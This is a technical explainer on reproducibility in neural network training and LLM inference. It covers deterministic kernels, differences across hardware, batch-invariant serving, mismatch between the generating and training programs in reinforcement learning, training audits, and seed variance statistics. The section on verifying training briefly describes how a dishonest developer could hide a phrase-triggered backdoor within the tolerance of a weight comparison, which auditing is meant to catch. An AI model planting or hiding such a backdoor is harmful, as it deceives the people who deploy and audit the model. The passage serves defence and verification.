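Determinism is most useful for debugging. Suppose the classifier's loss jumps at step 18,000. If the run is deterministic, the team can restart from an earlier checkpoint, see the same jump and examine what led to it. Otherwise the jump may not happen again. This matters most in long, expensive runs. Qiang and colleagues say that companies training large language models increasingly make determinism standard practice for such reasons.

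Determinism also makes regression testing, which checks that a change to the code hasn't broken anything, much more sensitive. If the team reorganises its code without meaning to change the calculation, the fingerprint should stay the same. Without determinism, the team can only check that the score falls within its usual range, and a small mistake might not move it outside that range. A different fingerprint doesn't prove that the new code is wrong, since a harmless change in the order of additions also changes the fingerprint. Many of these tests need only short runs, so the slowdown hardly matters.

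Determinism helps less in comparing two methods. Training the baseline and the new method with the same seed removes some differences between them, such as the order of the photographs. But the new method changes the weights at the first step, and the two runs then diverge as they would after any other small change. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, altering a single bit moved the final score by 0.12 points. The team therefore still needs several seeds to estimate how much of its one-point lead is due to chance. Determinism is more useful for studying the divergence itself, as in the experiment by Kwok and colleagues, who needed it to separate the effect of their change from GPU noise.

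Zhuang and colleagues argue that deterministic tools are critical in safety-sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, because models with the same overall accuracy can differ considerably in how they treat small groups of people. Determinism would let an auditor retrain the same model if the hardware and software also stayed the same. It would not make the model fairer, and it could hide these differences if the developer never tried another seed.

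AMD recommends deterministic mode for debugging and validation, but not for long production runs. NVIDIA's TAO has had most of the deterministic settings on by default since version 7.0.1. The slowdowns above vary too much for one rule to suit everyone, but a team can time its own program for a few hundred steps with the settings on and off. If the difference is a few per cent, it seems worth leaving them on for the whole run. If training would take twice as long, the team would usually learn more by using that time to train with a second seed.

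## Keeping results identical across machines, clusters and generated text

Deterministic settings make a run repeatable on one computer, but the same run can still produce different weights on another. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained networks on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software version, seed and deterministic settings, and the resulting networks still differed. Few teams reproducing an experiment have exactly the original hardware, so most will meet this problem.

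### Why another machine gives different numbers

A deterministic kernel always adds numbers in the same order on one GPU, but the order may be different on another. GPUs have different numbers of processors, and libraries divide long sums to use all of them. Because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition, two GPUs can produce different results even if each produces the same result on every run.

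Single operations can also give different results on different hardware. Many processors can compute a × b + c either in one fused step, rounding once, or as a multiplication and then an addition, rounding after each. On a computer that keeps only three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.0088 in one step. In two steps, the product 5.6088 is rounded to 5.61 and the answer is 0.01. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B* that compilers make this choice differently for different hardware, and that Apple's GPUs turn numbers extremely close to zero into zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.

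A new library version can bring new kernels, which can change a program's results. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the driver sometimes translates a program into machine instructions as the program loads. Updating the driver can therefore also change the results, even if nobody has edited the program.

Large models add another cause of differing results, because developers split the work across many GPUs. In data parallelism, each GPU has a copy of the model and handles part of the batch. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each matrix product, and in context parallelism they share a long text. All three break sums into partial sums, so changing the number of GPUs changes the order of addition. In *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), splitting a language model with 8 billion weights across four GPUs instead of two changed some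 of the tokens it predicted, even before any training. With 4-bit numbers, which make training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as with the usual 16-bit numbers.

Keeping the same number of GPUs and the same split avoids most of this. Researchers also have to fix how the GPUs combine their partial sums, which they can do by setting `NCCL_ALGO=Ring`. Otherwise, the method used by NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network. Exact repetition under these conditions can add little overhead. Rhyner and colleagues cite a figure of 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core training software.

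Reproducing a run is hard when it restarts after a failure, because the cluster may come back with fewer GPUs and most data loaders then deal out the data in a different order. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining a single numbered stream of text before dividing it among GPUs. With eight GPUs, GPU 3 takes pieces 3, 11, 19 and so on. With six, it takes pieces 3, 9, 15 and so on, but each training step still covers the same pieces. The checkpoint records the position in the stream. This keeps the data order the same, but the order in which the GPUs add their gradients needs a separate rule.

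### Fixing every operation, or avoiding rounding

RepDL (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025) is a Microsoft library that replaces PyTorch's operations with versions meant to give identical results on any CPU or GPU.

Basic operations must be correctly rounded, meaning that the answer is the exact mathematical result, rounded once to a 32-bit number in the standard way. Only one number meets this requirement, so all correct implementations agree. Ordinary libraries don't guarantee correct rounding for functions such as the logarithm, whose precision differs between the GNU and Intel libraries. RepDL uses special mathematical libraries that do guarantee it, or computes extra digits before rounding.

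RepDL runs everything built from basic operations in a fixed order. By default, it adds the terms of a sum from first to last. It also has a pairwise version, which adds neighbouring terms, then adds the resulting totals in pairs, and so on. The pairwise version has a different name, so nobody can switch to it by accident. Adding from first to last need not be slow on a GPU, because a neural network usually needs a great many separate sums at once and each core can work through whole sums by itself. Some layers of ResNet-50, a common image network, need 802,816 sums per photograph, while an NVIDIA A100 has 6,912 cores.

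The operations within a formula also need a fixed order. Batch normalisation, a standard layer in image networks, subtracts a mean, divides by a measure of spread, multiplies by a weight and adds a constant. Dividing the weight by the spread beforehand is equivalent in algebra but rounds differently, so RepDL gives each version its own name. It also turns off the compiler options that rearrange formulas, but allows the fused step described above. RepOps, the library Donaghy and colleagues used, forbids the fused step. Either convention works if everybody follows it, but a run with one library shouldn't be expected to match a run with the other.

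The code repository for Microsoft's *RepDL* library includes an example that trains a network on pictures of handwritten digits. The trained network labels 98.04% of 10,000 test pictures correctly, and the example prints fingerprints of the starting weights, the trained weights and the outputs. Microsoft says the fingerprints match across devices but doesn't name the devices. It also warns that PyTorch's own matrix product, division and square root can give different results on different devices, even in deterministic mode.

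This is a very easy test, and the slowdown is unclear because Xie and colleagues give no timings, saying only that RepDL can degrade performance "mildly". The library covers only some of PyTorch's functions and only 32-bit numbers, whereas large models mostly train with 16 bits or fewer. The matrix units that make such training fast follow no common rounding standard. RepDL might suit the classifier team, but it isn't yet an option for a modern language model.

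Rhyner and colleagues instead avoid rounding in the sums. Their method, CertiSum, works with a format in which 4-bit numbers can take only a few values, such as 0.5, 3 or 6, and each block of 32 numbers shares a scale that multiplies them. Products of such numbers have few digits, so the 32-bit total can usually hold their sum exactly, in which case the order of addition doesn't matter. This was true of 99.2% of the matrix-product results they examined. CertiSum quickly checks whether a result is guaranteed to be exact and, if the check fails, recomputes it with slower, exact arithmetic. For some operations, including attention, it uses exact arithmetic from the start.

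In 200-step runs, the training states matched bit for bit between an AMD and an NVIDIA GPU model, and between different ways of splitting the work on the AMD GPUs. With larger inputs, training steps took 11.8% to 60.5% longer than in ordinary 4-bit training, and with smaller inputs they took up to 77.3% longer. The method depends on the 4-bit format, so it can't reproduce a run that used 16-bit numbers.

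### Does saving the random generator's state help?

Identical arithmetic won't produce identical results if the random choices differ. A seed is often too small to describe a generator's full internal state, and libraries expand the same seed into different states. Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, tested whether saving the full state solves this problem, using two common generators and four Python libraries.

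One of the generators was the Mersenne Twister, whose state consists of 624 integers and a position. With the seed 42, the original program's first decimal number was 0.37454. NumPy's older interface gave the same number, but Python's `random` module gave 0.63943 and PyTorch gave 0.88227. After the researchers loaded the full state into each library, Python and both of NumPy's interfaces produced the original numbers. PyTorch still began with 0.88227 because it converts the generator's integers into decimals differently. It also skipped every other number when generating 32-bit integers. Users can recover the missing integers by generating 64-bit integers and splitting each one into two 32-bit halves.

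No library reproduced the standard sequence of Philox, the other generator, on the first attempt. The researchers found workarounds for NumPy and TensorFlow, but not for PyTorch on a GPU. PyTorch lets users set only half of Philox's counter and returns only one of the four numbers Philox generates at each step.

Bertrand and colleagues call several of these differences flaws, which seems harsh, because a library can produce good random numbers without matching another library's sequence. But a saved state isn't a portable record, so if the classifier team wants somebody to rebuild its experiment in another library, it should save the results of the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the photographs. Donaghy and colleagues' solution is to compute each random number directly from the seed and that number's position in the sequence, with the same code on every device.

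### Why the same prompt gets different answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program running it usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, but at a setting called temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one. In practice, the same prompt often gets different answers even at this setting, although the answers should be identical.

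Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a server can compute different results for the same prompt mainly because it processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. When a batch is too small to keep every processor busy with whole sums, the kernel splits each sum between several processors, which changes the rounding. The server is deterministic for a given batch, but users can't see or control who else is using it. Many people blamed GPU threads that finish in an unpredictable order, but this is mostly wrong. Generating text needs only the forward pass, which normally contains no atomic additions, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same result every time.

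The laboratory asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The two continuations were probably almost equally likely, so a tiny rounding difference was enough to change which one the model chose, and the rest of the response depended on that choice.

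The remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For matrix products, the laboratory used one kernel configuration for all sizes, which ran about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Attention was harder because long texts need to be split. If a text has 1,000 earlier tokens, a normal kernel might divide them into four groups of 250 when it has four processors to fill, and into a different number of groups when the batch changes. The batch-invariant version fixes the group size. With a size of 256, for example, the same text always splits into three groups of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

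Developers adopted the idea quickly. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, have deterministic modes based on it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests in which normal mode produced up to 18 different answers to one prompt over 50 trials, while deterministic mode always produced only one. SGLang also accepts a seed for each request, so answers can repeat even at higher temperatures. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as beta, but lists dozens of tested models and support for NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware.

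Speed was the main obstacle. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request in a batch of eleven had to be deterministic, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Detent identifies which kernel choices depend on the batch, fixes them in advance and tunes them for the expected traffic.

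| Source | What ran | Time compared with normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | modified vLLM, 8-billion-weight model on one GPU | 1.6 times (42 seconds instead of 26) |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang's deterministic mode, 8-billion-weight model on one GPU | 1.24 to 1.55 times |
| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, models with 30 and 70 billion weights on four GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 times |
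| Xin and colleagues, November 2026 | Detent, same models | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

Detent's low cost depends on the tuning. Settings made for one type of traffic took up to 4.17 times as long on another.

Some model developers now design for reproducible results from the start. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for every stage from training to use. For attention, DeepSeek wrote one kernel that processes a text on a single processor and another that spreads it over several, and designed both to add in the same order. In training, each processor adds to its own buffer, and the buffers are then combined in a fixed order, which avoids atomic additions. DeepSeek calls the overhead minimal.

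Batch effects are large enough to matter for published scores. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Some of those changes will cancel out in the total score, but an improvement of half a point on GSM8K is fewer than seven extra correct answers. Researchers who run open-weight models themselves can turn on a deterministic mode and record the GPU and software versions, while those who use a hosted model depend on the company to do so.

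### When generation and training disagree

The same rounding differences can ruin reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a program scores them, and training then makes the tokens in good answers more likely. Most teams generate the answers with a fast program such as vLLM and compute the weight updates with a different one. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs load the same weights but assign different probabilities to the same token because their kernels, orders of addition and number formats differ.

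The simplest methods assume on-policy training, in which the model being trained generates the answers. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.50 and the training program gives it 0.40, the token appears in the data 25% more often than it would at the training program's probability, so it has too much influence on the update. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying the token's contribution by 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8.

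*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from a mathematics problem in which the generating program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program's most likely token was a colon and a line break. Most differences in log probability between the two programs were tiny, but the largest was about 1.0, so one program assigned the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

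To test whether this mismatch does harm, the researchers built VeXact, a generating program that matches the training program bit for bit. They trained a model with 30 billion weights, using either vLLM or VeXact to generate the text. With vLLM, the average training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on a separate maths test fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training stayed stable, and the reward reached 0.753 and the test score 0.534. This is good evidence that the mismatch alone can make training collapse.

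Some remedies don't require exact agreement. In Thinking Machines Lab's experiment, a run without any correction collapsed, but a run with importance weighting trained about as smoothly as one with identical probabilities. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists switching to a more precise 16-bit format, which reduces the differences. Weighting takes less computation than exact agreement but is less complete, because updates still improve the probabilities computed by the training software and may not improve the generating program's probabilities in the same way. In a short test in the VeXact study, 17.3% of token probabilities moved the wrong way after an update.

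Getting results to agree also adds less time than it used to. Xin and colleagues matched every probability bit for bit, and a full training step took at most 18% longer than usual. Their run stayed stable, while the ordinary one collapsed.

Mismatches between the program that generates text and the program that trains the model make reinforcement learning papers harder to reproduce. If a second team runs a published method with another version of vLLM and training collapses, the method may not be at fault. Authors should therefore name both programs and their versions, and explain how they corrected for the mismatch.

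### Checking a training claim by rerunning part of it

Exact repetition also lets an outsider check how a developer made a model. Hatta objected that, with ordinary open releases, nobody can confirm that the published weights came from the published procedure. If training is exactly repeatable on the outsider's hardware, the outsider can load one checkpoint, rerun training up to the next one, and compare the fingerprint of the result with that of the next checkpoint. A match shows that this segment of the run was as described, and if every segment matches and the starting weights are right, the whole run was as described.

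Without exact repetition, the outsider can only check whether the weights are close. Srivastava and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers forged training records that passed such checks. A dishonest developer might exploit the allowed difference in weights to hide a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase.

Srivastava and colleagues imagine a small company that pays a service to train its model, later suspects something is wrong, and asks an auditor to repeat the training on a different type of GPU. The service and the auditor both compute each intermediate result with extra precision, such as 64 bits, and then round it to 32. Their results usually differ only in the extra digits, so the rounded values match. But occasionally the two results fall on either side of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 do when rounding to whole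 numbers. The service therefore logs which way it rounded the values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

Each side fingerprints its checkpoints and arranges the fingerprints in a Merkle tree, which combines them in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one remains at the top. If the top fingerprints match, so do all the checkpoints. If not, the two sides follow the mismatch down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes ten steps. A judge with little computing power can then rerun just the disputed part.

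The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for ResNet-50 and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Both models are tiny by current standards. An earlier scheme that compares the weights themselves at every step would have needed more than 140 times as much storage. But the auditor has to repeat the entire run, and the extra precision makes every step slower. The service also has to cooperate, although it fails the audit if it refuses to answer.

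*Verde* (2025) replaces the trusted auditor with several competing trainers. The client gives them all the same job and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee narrows the dispute to a single operation, computes it and rejects whoever got it wrong. RepOps ensures that honest trainers get the same result even on different hardware. The client has to pay for the training at least twice, and at least one trainer must be honest. That assumption could fail if the trainers collude, or if they all rent the same faulty data centre.

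The largest demonstration is OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion weights from Gensyn, which also developed RepOps. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 48 GPUs for about a month and published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a fingerprint for every step. Their audit program can replay a step on a single NVIDIA GPU, Apple computer or CPU. It computes each GPU's share in turn and adds the gradients in the order the cluster used. Judging by the measured training speed, one of the original GPUs would need about 15 minutes to replay a step and roughly a day to replay the 100 steps between checkpoints.

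Gensyn hopes that many volunteers will together cover all 80,957 steps. Complete coverage matters because checking a random 1% of the steps would have only a 1% chance of catching a developer who had tampered with a single step. Auditors also have to rely on RepOps, which Gensyn calls proprietary, and a mistake in it would appear in every replay. An audit also wouldn't reveal a backdoor hidden in the published data, although auditors could search the data for one.

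Training with RepOps was 5.2 times slower than with ordinary PyTorch on six machines and 6.8 times slower on one, not counting the time spent on fingerprints. To save time, the team used 8-bit numbers, which made the model's predictions somewhat worse, and trained on a tenth of the text that Ai2 had used for a similar model. OPEN-1B does worse than that model on benchmarks. CertiSum's much smaller slowdown suggests that exact agreement across hardware needn't slow training this much, but its bit-for-bit tests lasted 200 steps, and OPEN-1B's run was about 400 times as long.

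## Running several seeds and reporting the spread

Deterministic training with a fixed seed reproduces one result, which may not be typical of the method. If the classifier team happened to pick a seed that gives 94.0%, every rerun will give 94.0%, even if most other seeds would give about 93.4%.

Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, showed how much a conclusion can depend on the random seed. They trained ten image-network designs on six datasets, with ten seeds for each combination. On MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, the ranking of the designs changed greatly from one seed to the next. The ranking was more stable on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. A researcher who fixed one seed on MNIST would have had a repeatable ranking, but other seeds would have given different ones.

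A team needs to run several seeds to show that its training method beats the baseline, because that claim is about all the models the two methods might produce, and one model from each is a very small sample. It doesn't need other seeds if it claims only that the weights it has published score 94.0%.

### Choosing the seeds and reporting the runs

The team should choose its seeds before it sees any results, for example by writing the numbers 1 to 5 in the settings file and committing it. Otherwise the team may be tempted to keep adding seeds until the average looks good. The final runs should also use different seeds from those used to tune the hyperparameters, since a learning rate that did well with seed 1 may have done so by chance.

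The team then varies every source of randomness that should not affect whether its claim holds, including everything the seeds control, from the starting weights to dropout. If the claim should also hold for other photographs of the same kind, the team varies the split between training and test sets too.

Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured each source of variance separately on five tasks, with 200 training runs for each. The choice of data produced the most variance. Changing the starting weights, which most researchers vary, generally produced less than half as much. Repeating the hyperparameter search had about the same effect as changing the starting weights. Even in the task where it worked best, averaging many runs that differed only in their starting weights was about as informative as averaging two runs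 that varied everything. Varying everything and repeating the search for each of 100 runs took 1,070 hours. Doing one search and then varying the rest took 21 hours and was the best of the faster options.

Summers and Dinneen found that the source of randomness hardly affects how much accuracy varies. They trained 100 classifiers for each source, and the standard deviation of accuracy (roughly, how far a score typically lies from the average) was between 0.22 and 0.25 points whether they varied the starting weights, the data order, the augmentation or only the GPU library's rounding. Changing a single bit in a different starting weight in each run produced roughly as much variation. They used the same training and test photographs throughout, so their result doesn't conflict with the importance of the data. For a fixed dataset, it suggests that giving everything a new seed in each run is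 enough, and that there is little point in studying the sources one by one.

A paper should report every run, including the failures. In *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026), one method's training diverged on one of three seeds at one model size. The paper reports the average of the other two seeds and states that it leaves out the diverged run. Without that statement, readers would think the method is more reliable than it is.

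Authors also have to say what the number after "±" means. If five runs average 94.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the standard error of the average is 0.27 and the 95% confidence interval extends 0.74 on each side, so the same result could be reported as 94.0 ± 0.6, 94.0 ± 0.27 or 94.0 ± 0.74.

Running both methods with the same seeds and data splits, then analysing the difference within each pair of runs, can make a comparison more precise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a language model on artificial strings of brackets before ordinary text improves it. With three seeds, models with 3 billion weights scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 without the brackets, and gained 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points with them. Treating the six scores as unrelated gives a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 2.3 points for the gain, while using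 the pairs gives about 1.5 to 2.1. Pairing won't always help this much because, when the methods differ, two runs with the same seed soon diverge.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.6 points for both the baseline and the new classifier, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or about 0.85 points. Two equally good methods would then differ by a point or more about 24% of the time, so the original lead of 94.0% over 93.0% is weak evidence that the new classifier is better.

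With five seeds per method, the standard error of the difference between the averages is:

0.6 × √(2/5) = 0.38 points

A two-sided t-test at the 5% level accepts a gap as real only if equally good methods would produce one that large, in either direction, less than 5% of the time. For five runs per method, the gap has to exceed 2.306 standard errors:

2.306 × 0.38 = 0.88 points

If the five-run averages are also 94.0% and 93.0%, the new method passes. The 95% interval for its lead runs from 0.12 to 1.88 points, so the improvement could still be trivial. This is the right interval for comparing the methods, even though their separate intervals overlap (one reaches down to 93.3% and the other up to 93.7%). Readers often wrongly take such an overlap to mean that there is no difference.

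More seeds lower the threshold and make the test more likely to detect a small improvement:

| Seeds per method | Gap needed to pass | Chance of detecting a true gap of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.36 points | 12% |
| 5 | 0.88 points | 21% |
| 10 | 0.56 points | 42% |
| 24 | 0.35 points | 80% |

The usual approximation gives 23 seeds for the last row, and the exact calculation gives 24. A team with five seeds would miss a real half-point improvement about four times in five, so it shouldn't treat a non-significant result as proof that the methods are equal. The gap that a given number of seeds can establish scales with the standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.2 points, close to what Summers and Dinneen measured, five seeds would be enough to establish a gap of 0.29 points.

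Reporting only the best seed can undo the benefit of running several. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or 0.92 points in this example. A team that compares its best of ten runs with an average run of the baseline could therefore get almost all of a one-point lead from selection alone.

Bouthillier and colleagues proposed a different test in 2021. It measures how often method A beats method B in paired runs, and they count 75% as a meaningful advantage. With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a 75% win rate corresponds to a true gap of about 0.57 points. They recommend 29 pairs, which should miss an advantage of this size only 5% of the time. A result passes if the lower end of the win rate's confidence interval is above 50% and the upper end is above 75%. The second condition is lenient, since a method that wins 20 of 29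 pairs passes with a win rate of only 69% and an interval of roughly 52% to 86%.

In their simulations, comparing single runs gave a false alarm about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Their test reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%. Comparing averages of 50 runs missed more improvements than comparing single runs, about 90%, because the researchers required a fixed gap as large as a typical published improvement. A t-test avoids this problem by adjusting the required gap to the spread and the number of runs.

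### Is the variation a threat or mostly harmless?

In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (2020), Pham, Qian and colleagues trained each of several image networks 16 times with identical settings. For one small network, accuracy ranged from 8.6% to 99.0% because four of the runs failed almost completely. After they excluded such failures, the largest range for any network was 10.8 points. Even with fixed seeds, the software and GPU alone caused a range of up to 2.9 points.

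They pointed to a paper that claimed a 0.8-point improvement over the network with the 2.9-point range. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a range grows with the number of runs. For 16 normally distributed scores, the range averages about 3.5 standard deviations, so a 2.9-point range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. That would still make a 0.8-point gain from a single run unconvincing. Of 225 papers from leading conferences that trained and tested such systems, only 19.5% used several identical runs. In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners, 53.7% did not know, or weren't sure, that results varied at all.

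Keller Jordan argued in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* that much of this variation is an illusion created by small test sets. He trained a classifier 60,000 times at each of several training lengths on CIFAR-10, the set of small pictures that Summers and Dinneen also used. After 64 passes through the data, the average accuracy was 94.42%, and some seeds gave more than 95%. He then split the 10,000 test pictures into halves. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 percentage points, so almost none of their advantage carried over to new pictures.

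This happens because the networks make nearly independent errors. In one example, 36.2% of the networks classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% did. Each difficult picture therefore works like the toss of a biased coin, and some networks score higher on a particular test set without being better classifiers.

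Jordan estimated that accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points on the test set, but only 0.033 on the unlimited supply of similar pictures from which the test set came. He also derived a formula for classifiers with two categories. If the true quality of the networks hardly varies, the variance of the test error is about the error rate divided by twice the number of test examples. For a 6% error rate and 10,000 photographs:

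√(0.06 / 20,000) = 0.0017, or 0.17 points

This is good evidence that someone who wants a classifier to use gains almost nothing by training many and keeping the one with the best score. It is less reassuring for someone comparing methods, because they see scores on a test set, and the score from a single run still has the full 0.149 points of noise, whatever its cause. Jordan suggests that practitioners can be confident in a single run per configuration, which seems right only when the gap between methods is much larger than that noise. Averaging over seeds or using a larger test set would reduce the noise.

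Running more seeds can't remove every effect of a small test set. All the runs are tested on the same photographs, which may favour one method by chance. An accuracy of 94% on 10,000 photographs has a sampling error of about 0.24 points however many times the team retrains, though some of this error cancels when both methods are tested on the same photographs.

Jordan also found cases in which some seeds do produce better models than others. After only four passes through the training data, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.56 points on the test set and 0.52 on the distribution the test images came from. Fine-tuning BERT-large, a 2018 language model, gave 2.24 and 2.08, while the smaller BERT-base gave 0.80 and 0.21. True differences between models were also larger when the test data came from a different source. For networks trained on ImageNet's photographs, the estimated spread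 in true accuracy was 0.034 points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Seed variation is therefore harmless when a stable network is trained for long enough and tested on the kind of data it learned from, but a team can't assume these conditions hold without several runs.

### What newer work says about language models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained the five smallest Pythia models with nine new seeds each, which made 50 runs with the originals. Most were reassuringly alike in how they learned and how well they scored. But of the ten runs with 410 million weights, two suffered sudden jumps in loss and ended well below the others. Somebody who had picked three of those ten runs at random would have missed both failures 47% of the time. On individual multiple-choice questions, agreement between seeds was only about halfway between chance and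 perfect.

Some benchmarks are much noisier than others. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds, and found that most benchmark scores varied widely even when only the starting weights changed. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, was relatively stable. In the bracket experiment above, the gain in the average score was steady, but the effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across the same three seeds. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested the same general idea in several languages and found setups that helped in some of their three runs and hurt in others, so a single seed could have supported either conclusion.

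The same problem affects research on reasoning. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model repeatedly with the same data and settings, changing only the seed, and generated the answers at temperature 0. The variation between training runs was about twice as large as the error bar papers usually report, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. The project had previously treated differences smaller than this run-to-run variation as real effects.

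Many papers on pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model, still use one seed. *SPICE* (2026) reports using one seed so that more of its computing budget can go to tuning hyperparameters. This is reasonable when a badly tuned baseline would distort the comparison more than noise would. The paper also cites a closely related study in which losses had a standard deviation of up to 0.011 across four seeds, and it rounds its own losses to two decimal places, so readers can tell that a gap of 0.01 means little.

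*Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026) instead reran some experiments with the same seed and got losses within 0.0029 of the originals. The paper rightly calls this a check of repeatability, since the reruns don't test other starting weights or data orders.

### Does the order of the data matter more than the starting weights?

Ordinary shuffling of the training data seems to cause about as much variation as changing the starting weights, though the evidence is mixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five language models for each kind of variation. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Five runs are too few to show whether these standard deviations really differ. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examined variants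 of Pythia and suggests that data order may matter somewhat more than starting weights in determining which training examples influence the model.

*The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) shows that the order of training examples can have a far larger effect when the examples aren't reshuffled for each pass. LeDoux trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973, using 0.3% of the possible pairs. With a fresh shuffle for each pass, the network got 0.30% of the test pairs right after 5,000 passes. With one random shuffle repeated in every pass, it reached 99.5%, as it did with an order designed to have structure. Sorting the examples by their answers prevented learning.

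Each update moves the weights, which changes the gradient of the next batch. Fresh shuffles make these effects point in different directions, so they largely cancel, while a repeated order lets them build up.

This is an extreme case. In a one-seed test with a smaller modulus and 26.5% of the pairs, the fresh shuffle also worked, and the fixed orders were only about 20% faster. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty in Pythia models and found that differences in training stability were smaller in larger models. Still, changing the shuffling seed tests only random orders, so authors should state whether their program shuffles once or before every pass. A team that gets this detail wrong when reproducing the experiment might see a much larger change than any seed would produce.

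### When a model can be trained only once

A team that can do only one full-sized run can still estimate part of the spread, most directly by repeating smaller runs. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes a new language model design and compares it with three alternatives, using three seeds each, but only at a small size. The new design had a clearly lower loss than all three. With three runs, the 95% interval extends 4.30 standard errors on each side, compared with about 2 for a large sample, so this approach works best for large effects.

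Small runs don't show whether the spread is the same at full size. Both failures that van der Wal and colleagues found were at the largest size they trained, and the scores of the 40 smaller runs showed no comparable warning signs.

Resampling the test set takes very little compute. In a bootstrap, the team draws 10,000 photographs at random from its 10,000 test photographs, allowing repeats, and scores both classifiers on that draw. It repeats this thousands of times to see how much the gap between them varies. Every model should be scored on the same draw, because a hard draw lowers all their scores together. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) ranked eight language models by how reproducible their results were, then resampled the prompts in this way. The bottom model kept its place in 99% of the draws, but the middle four kept theirs in only 27% to 48%. This method measures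 the uncertainty from the choice of test questions but not the uncertainty from one training run to another, which was larger in the reasoning project.

If the team has saved the full training state at 80% of the run, it can also train five versions of the last fifth with different data orders. This takes as much compute as 1.8 full runs instead of five. But all five versions share the same starting weights and early training, so an unusually good or bad early part affects them all. Summers and Dinneen found that the spread in final accuracy shrank gradually as they introduced randomness later, so late branches will probably understate the spread between full runs.

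Comparing the last checkpoints of a single run takes even less compute. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion weights, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the final checkpoints of one run also tended to vary more between runs. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the scores of a 1-billion-weight model's last 30 checkpoints spanned 1.7 points. A one-point lead at a single checkpoint would therefore mean little, and averaging the last few checkpoints would give a steadier score. But the correlation mostly helps to identify noisy benchmarks, because checkpoints from one run can't show how often a new run would fail.

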